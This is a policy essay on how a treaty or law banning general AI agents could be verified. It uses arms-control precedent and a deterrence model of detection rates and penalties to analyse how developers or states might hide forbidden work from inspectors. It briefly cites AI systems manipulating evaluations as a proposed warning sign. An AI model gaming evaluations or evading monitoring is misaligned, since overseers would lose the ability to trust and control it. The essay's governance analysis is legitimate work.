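A tool-only law could copy the division between a broad ban and narrow triggers for inspection. It would forbid general agents by capability or purpose, and require developers to declare any work that crosses a line inspectors can measure, such as a certain amount of training compute or more than 1,000 sandboxes at once. Crossing the line would be legal, but failing to declare it would be a violation, and nobody would need to prove what the project was for. MIRI's draft agreement instead bans work above its highest compute limits, so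 it also stops large tools.

How well this would work depends on the stage of AI development, as a comparison with chemistry and biology suggests.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | General AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable sites | Plants built for toxic, corrosive ingredients | Few; most biological facilities of some size could be used | Large data centres for frontier training; none for a small fine-tuning run |
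| Number of sites | Limited | Thousands or tens of thousands in the United States alone | 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide; many more small ones |
| Amount needed | Usually tonnes | A small sample, which the maker can grow | Thousands of chips to train a frontier model; one server to run many existing ones |
| What a test shows | The chemical | The microbe, but not the plan for it | What the model can do, but not what its owner does with it |

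Frontier AI training, like the chemical industry, depends on specialised equipment that inspectors can trace. Inspectors have nothing comparable to trace in biology, because a sample can multiply in ordinary equipment.

A finished model is easier to copy than a chemical or a microbe. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a one-gigabit connection in less than half an hour. Someone who steals the weights has an exact copy and can run it the same day on a rented server, whereas a stolen microbe has to be kept alive, grown and spread, and even skilled teams have failed at this. A chemical-style inspection regime would therefore have to protect the weights at declared sites as well as count the chips that produced them, and it would come too late for capable models whose weights are already public.

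## How reliable must detection be?

Negotiators of nuclear arms treaties never expected to catch every violation. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that American experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty that nobody could reach. They asked instead whether verification was adequate, and rated their confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low.

An American paper on the US-Soviet missile treaty of 1979, *SALT II*, called verification adequate if it had a high chance of discovering strategically significant cheating early enough for the United States to react. It did not have to detect every small departure from the treaty's text.

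Paul Nitze, who negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), gave the best-known definition of effective verification. He considered verification effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit" (quoted in Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

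Under a tool-only rule, an employee who leaves a coding agent running overnight breaks the law but gains the company little. A thousand agents doing AI research for six months could put the company well ahead of its rivals. By Nitze's standard, detection is good enough if it would reliably find the thousand agents, even if it misses the employee. Baker's addition requires that it also catch a company where hundreds of employees leave an agent running every night.

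People can always argue about what counts as a significant violation. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the treaty on missile defences, but it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that supporters of arms control dismissed Soviet violations as irrelevant, and cited the development of the SS-25 missile as a serious one. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification observes that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. Opponents of a tool-only rule could likewise keep asking for more certainty, and supporters could keep calling violations minor.

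The significance of a violation also depends on what everyone else has. Ford pointed out that if China had 200 to 300 warheads, secretly making material for 30 more would not entirely upset the balance, but in a world without nuclear weapons, the first warhead would matter immediately. A successful tool-only rule would create something like that disarmed world, because a developer that secretly used general agents would have an advantage nobody else had. A ban therefore needs better detection than a limit that lets everyone keep some agents.

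### After detection

In January 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé argued in the journal Foreign Affairs that detecting a violation is not enough, because only the consequences determine whether the violator gains in the end. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), his earlier study for the RAND Corporation, considered four consequences: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go beyond this.

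Restoring the position would be difficult with AI, because a country that gave up agents for a year would have to restart a year behind a rival whose agents had been helping to build better models in the meantime. With missiles, a country that discovers a rival's extra ones can build more of its own.

A simple model shows how the chance of detection and the size of the penalty work together. Suppose a developer gains *G* if it breaks the rule unnoticed, loses *L* if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing extra if it obeys. If *p* is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is:

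(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

The rule deters a developer that cares only about expected value when this is below zero, which means:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain is 4, the required chance of detection depends on the penalty as follows.

| Loss if caught (*L*) | Detection needed when *G* = 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 12 | 25% |
| 36 | 10% |

A fine worth a quarter of the gain would therefore deter only if inspectors caught at least four violators in five. A penalty worth three times the gain, perhaps the loss of a company's licence and chips, would deter even if they caught only one in four. In the earlier example of a secret team of 20 people, staff had an 18 per cent chance of exposing the project in a year, which would deter only if the penalty were more than four and a half times the gain.

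Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to governments. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writes that perfect verification is impossible and that an agreement should make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is rational.

The model assumes that a violator who is caught gains nothing. Inspectors can destroy a forbidden missile, but they can't be sure of destroying every copy of a model. If the violator keeps a share *k* of the gain, the condition becomes:

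*p* > *G* / ((1 − *k*)*G* + *L*)

If the gain is 4 and the penalty is 12, letting violators keep half the gain after being caught raises the required detection rate only from 25 to 29 per cent. If the penalty is 1, the formula gives 133 per cent. Even certain detection would not deter a violator then, because they would lose 1 and keep 2.

### Detection in time

Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month. Over a year, their chance of finding it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. But if the project takes only three months, they have a 27 per cent chance of finding it before it finishes. If a government then needs a month to investigate and act, inspectors must find the project in the first two months, and their chance of doing so is 19 per cent. To have a 72 per cent chance within three months, they would need about a one-in-three chance each month.

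Some forbidden work takes much less time. Each of the smaller fine-tuning experiments by Raoof and colleagues used 160 chip-hours, or ten hours on 16 chips. Inspectors are unlikely to catch training that short while it is happening, so they would have to look for the resulting agent in use.

Discovery after a project has finished can still deter if the violator expects a penalty. If the gain is 4 and the penalty is 12, a detection rate above 33 per cent is enough to deter a violator who would keep everything it gained, and 72 per cent over a year is well above that. But this works only if someone can still impose the penalty. A court can fine a company or withdraw its licence a year later, whereas other governments may not dare to punish a state that by then has the world's most capable agents.

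Arms inspectors have missed weapons for longer than three months. The INF Treaty prohibited Soviet SS-23 missiles after 1988. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the United States learned that there were some in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany only in 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own. None of the three countries belonged to the treaty, so it wasn't clear that the Soviet Union had broken it. The journal also lists three tests of effective verification, one of which is whether timely remedies can reverse the damage. A regulator could probably reverse the damage from an illegal customer service agent by switching it off, but not the damage from an agent that had already helped to design the next model.

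### Where the model breaks down

If a government believes that the first country to build very capable agents will dominate the century, the gain it expects from cheating could outweigh any penalty. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 12, the detection rate needed to deter it is 89 per cent. Bauschard (2026) doubts in *The Race to What?* that a lead would be so decisive. He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. But deterrence depends on what the violator believes, and Bauschard may not persuade a government that already thinks it is in a race.

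A government may also see more to gain from cheating if it suspects that its rival is cheating, because it wants to avoid falling behind. Wagman points out that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Weak detection can therefore lead two governments to break an agreement that both would rather keep.

A violation may go unpunished even when it is detected. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to enforce it. If there is only a one in three chance that governments will impose a penalty of 12, the expected penalty is 4, and the required detection rate rises from 25 to 50 per cent. A smaller penalty that a regulator imposes automatically may deter better than a severe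 one that ministers must first agree on.

Inspectors will also accuse some honest developers. In 1975 American officials looked into reports that the Soviet Union was trying to blind their satellites, perhaps with lasers. The light turned out to come from large gas fires along broken pipelines. If a developer that obeys the rule has a chance *f* of being wrongly punished, obeying has a cost too, and the condition becomes:

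*p* > (*G* + *fL*) / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 12, a 10 per cent chance of false punishment raises the required detection rate from 25 to 32.5 per cent. Harsher penalties can't bring it below 10 per cent, because an honest developer risks them too.

Requiring a second piece of evidence before acting protects honest developers but lets more violators escape. Suppose that two independent checks each catch half of all violators and wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest developers. Acting on one check gives a 50 per cent detection rate, well above the required 32.5 per cent. Acting only when both agree cuts false accusations to 1 per cent, but it also cuts detection to 25 per cent, just below the 26 per cent now required.

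The model has only one possible violator, but a real rule would have many. If ten developers cheat and inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching each one, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one escapes. Developers' incentives also differ. A penalty that would deter a large company may not deter a start-up close to bankruptcy, which has little to lose.

The same is true of countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China made an agreement but didn't enforce it elsewhere, it would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next country or company reached the same point. The proposal from Scher and colleagues therefore requires nearly every state to join, with sanctions for some that refuse.

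### Adding a second barrier or a safety margin

One response to weak detection is to also cap the computing used for training, as MIRI's draft agreement does. Suppose inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of recognising a forbidden agent and a 60 per cent chance of noticing the illegal training run behind it. If the two are independent, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.75 × 0.4, or 70 per cent. The chance stays at 25 per cent if someone makes the agent from existing weights with a few hours of training, because that would not exceed the cap.

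*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder limit, in which the United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that self-improving AI will need huge additional capacity, so even a coarse agreement would delay it significantly. Inspectors could check this limit more easily than most because satellites can track the construction of very large sites. The limit would not affect agents in existing data centres.

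Regulators could also set the legal limit well below the level they think could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose low compute thresholds partly because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they think the harm from setting a threshold too high would be massive.

A margin of this kind also gives inspectors time. Suppose the danger begins with agents that can complete 64-hour tasks, and the law forbids agents that can complete tasks longer than eight hours. A secret project that starts at the legal limit would have to double its agent's time horizon three times to reach the danger point. At the pace AISI estimated in February for cyber tasks, one doubling every 4.7 months, this would take about 14 months. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of detecting the project each month, they would have about a 77 per cent chance of detecting it before the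 agent became dangerous.

The calculation fails if the violator can start with a model already past the danger point. The lower limit would also take more lawful tools away from everyone who obeys.

### Threats of sabotage and sanctions

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states use the threat of sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage its AI project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary.

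In the model, successful sabotage removes the gain, so it could deter a government that no fine or sanction would. It also needs no treaty or court. But rivals still have to find the project before it finishes.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, have doubted that states could judge a rival's progress well enough, or disrupt it reliably enough, for the threat of disruption to keep the peace. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate against an attack that everyone would see. Here a government would have to decide when a gradual improvement in software justified an attack, and its rival might disagree about where that point was. A government that judged wrongly could bomb a data centre doing lawful work.

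The threat of sabotage also works best against large, concentrated projects. Once a developer has copied a model's weights to several countries, destroying one site does not remove the agent. Sabotage might help enforce a limit on frontier training, but it would be a poor way to stop a company from running agents on a few rented servers.

Economic pressure carries less risk of war. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling its rival to get a deal that binds both countries. This threat could help get an agreement signed. After that, it would deter cheating only if the United States held some pressure in reserve and could tell when to use it.

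### Starting with narrower promises

ABC News reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei had ranked possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty. He thought a ban on certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be harder still.

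This order reflects political difficulty, and ranking the measures by how hard they are to verify would give a different one. Few governments would openly oppose a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, but verifying it would raise most of the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention. Testing before release is easier to verify because inspectors have access to the model. A tool-only rule would be harder both to agree on and to verify than any of these.

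Amodei defends the speed limit by arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent. This fits Ford's point about warhead numbers. If everyone may keep improving AI at a moderate pace, a cheater gains less than under a complete ban, so weaker detection may be enough.

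*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and includes speed limits among five principles for a law. It also announces a small experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

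Resident evaluators could check much of this promise. They would need the date training ended and a complete log of the model's use over the next two weeks. They would have to judge the purpose of any research jobs the model ran, but if it ran none, they would not have to decide whether it had worked as a tool or an agent. The promise leaves Anthropic free to use older models as agents during those two weeks.

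A promise that is easy to check may achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come before AI reaches a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. To judge that pace, the Americans would still need good evidence of what China was doing.

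Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating a permanent speed. Such signs might include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations. Specified kinds of development would slow or stop when these signs appeared. Nothing would have to slow before then, which should make the agreement easier to sign. However, each government would have to trust the other's measurements, and by Amodei's account of the past few months, the rapid growth in AI's share of research may already be happening.

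### Preparing to verify before there is a deal

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an agreement on AI arms control. Since then there have been small steps. The think tank IFP reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. It recommends using the US dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before anyone needs them. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

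The most detailed joint work by Chinese and Western authors is Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. Judging by the names, the first relies on people examining a developer's work, the second on technical proofs of what the developer did, and the third on monitoring the chips and data centres it used.

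Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that more research and testing are needed to find arrangements both countries can accept. For a tool-only rule, verifiers would first need to replace the claim "this company has no agents" with narrower claims, such as that no model at a named site can start a training job without a person's approval. Inspectors could test claims like this, and several together might cover the violations that matter most.

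Joint research on verification is also useful before any treaty exists, because each side would need to trust the equipment. Chinese officials would probably not trust a power sensor that American engineers designed alone, and vice versa. But Fetter (1998), writing about nuclear disarmament, warned that verification will never be effective enough to substitute for good relations between nations. He thought it could consolidate existing trust, which is less than Wagman hopes for.

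### Rejecting the rule

Dodge and Hochberg consider the whole approach a mistake. They argue that a single model can do legal work, fraud and protein research on the same day, which leaves an inspector nothing to count. They call verification against an adversary "almost impossible". They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American companies would obey because courts would make them. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their paper containing the verification argument.

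The example of the single model is a good objection to rules about use, especially a tool-only rule. Their claim that chip-hours cannot be inspected or limited is much weaker. Inspectors can count chips at declared sites and check what share of their hours the operator has accounted for, though small and hidden clusters remain a problem. Their argument about obedience would also apply to any treaty with an authoritarian state, including the nuclear agreements that the United States signed because it judged imperfect verification good enough.

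Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep advanced chips, tools and cloud services from China without asking for its cooperation. This policy also needs detection. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. The United States would have to find these evasions with no right to inspect data centres in China.
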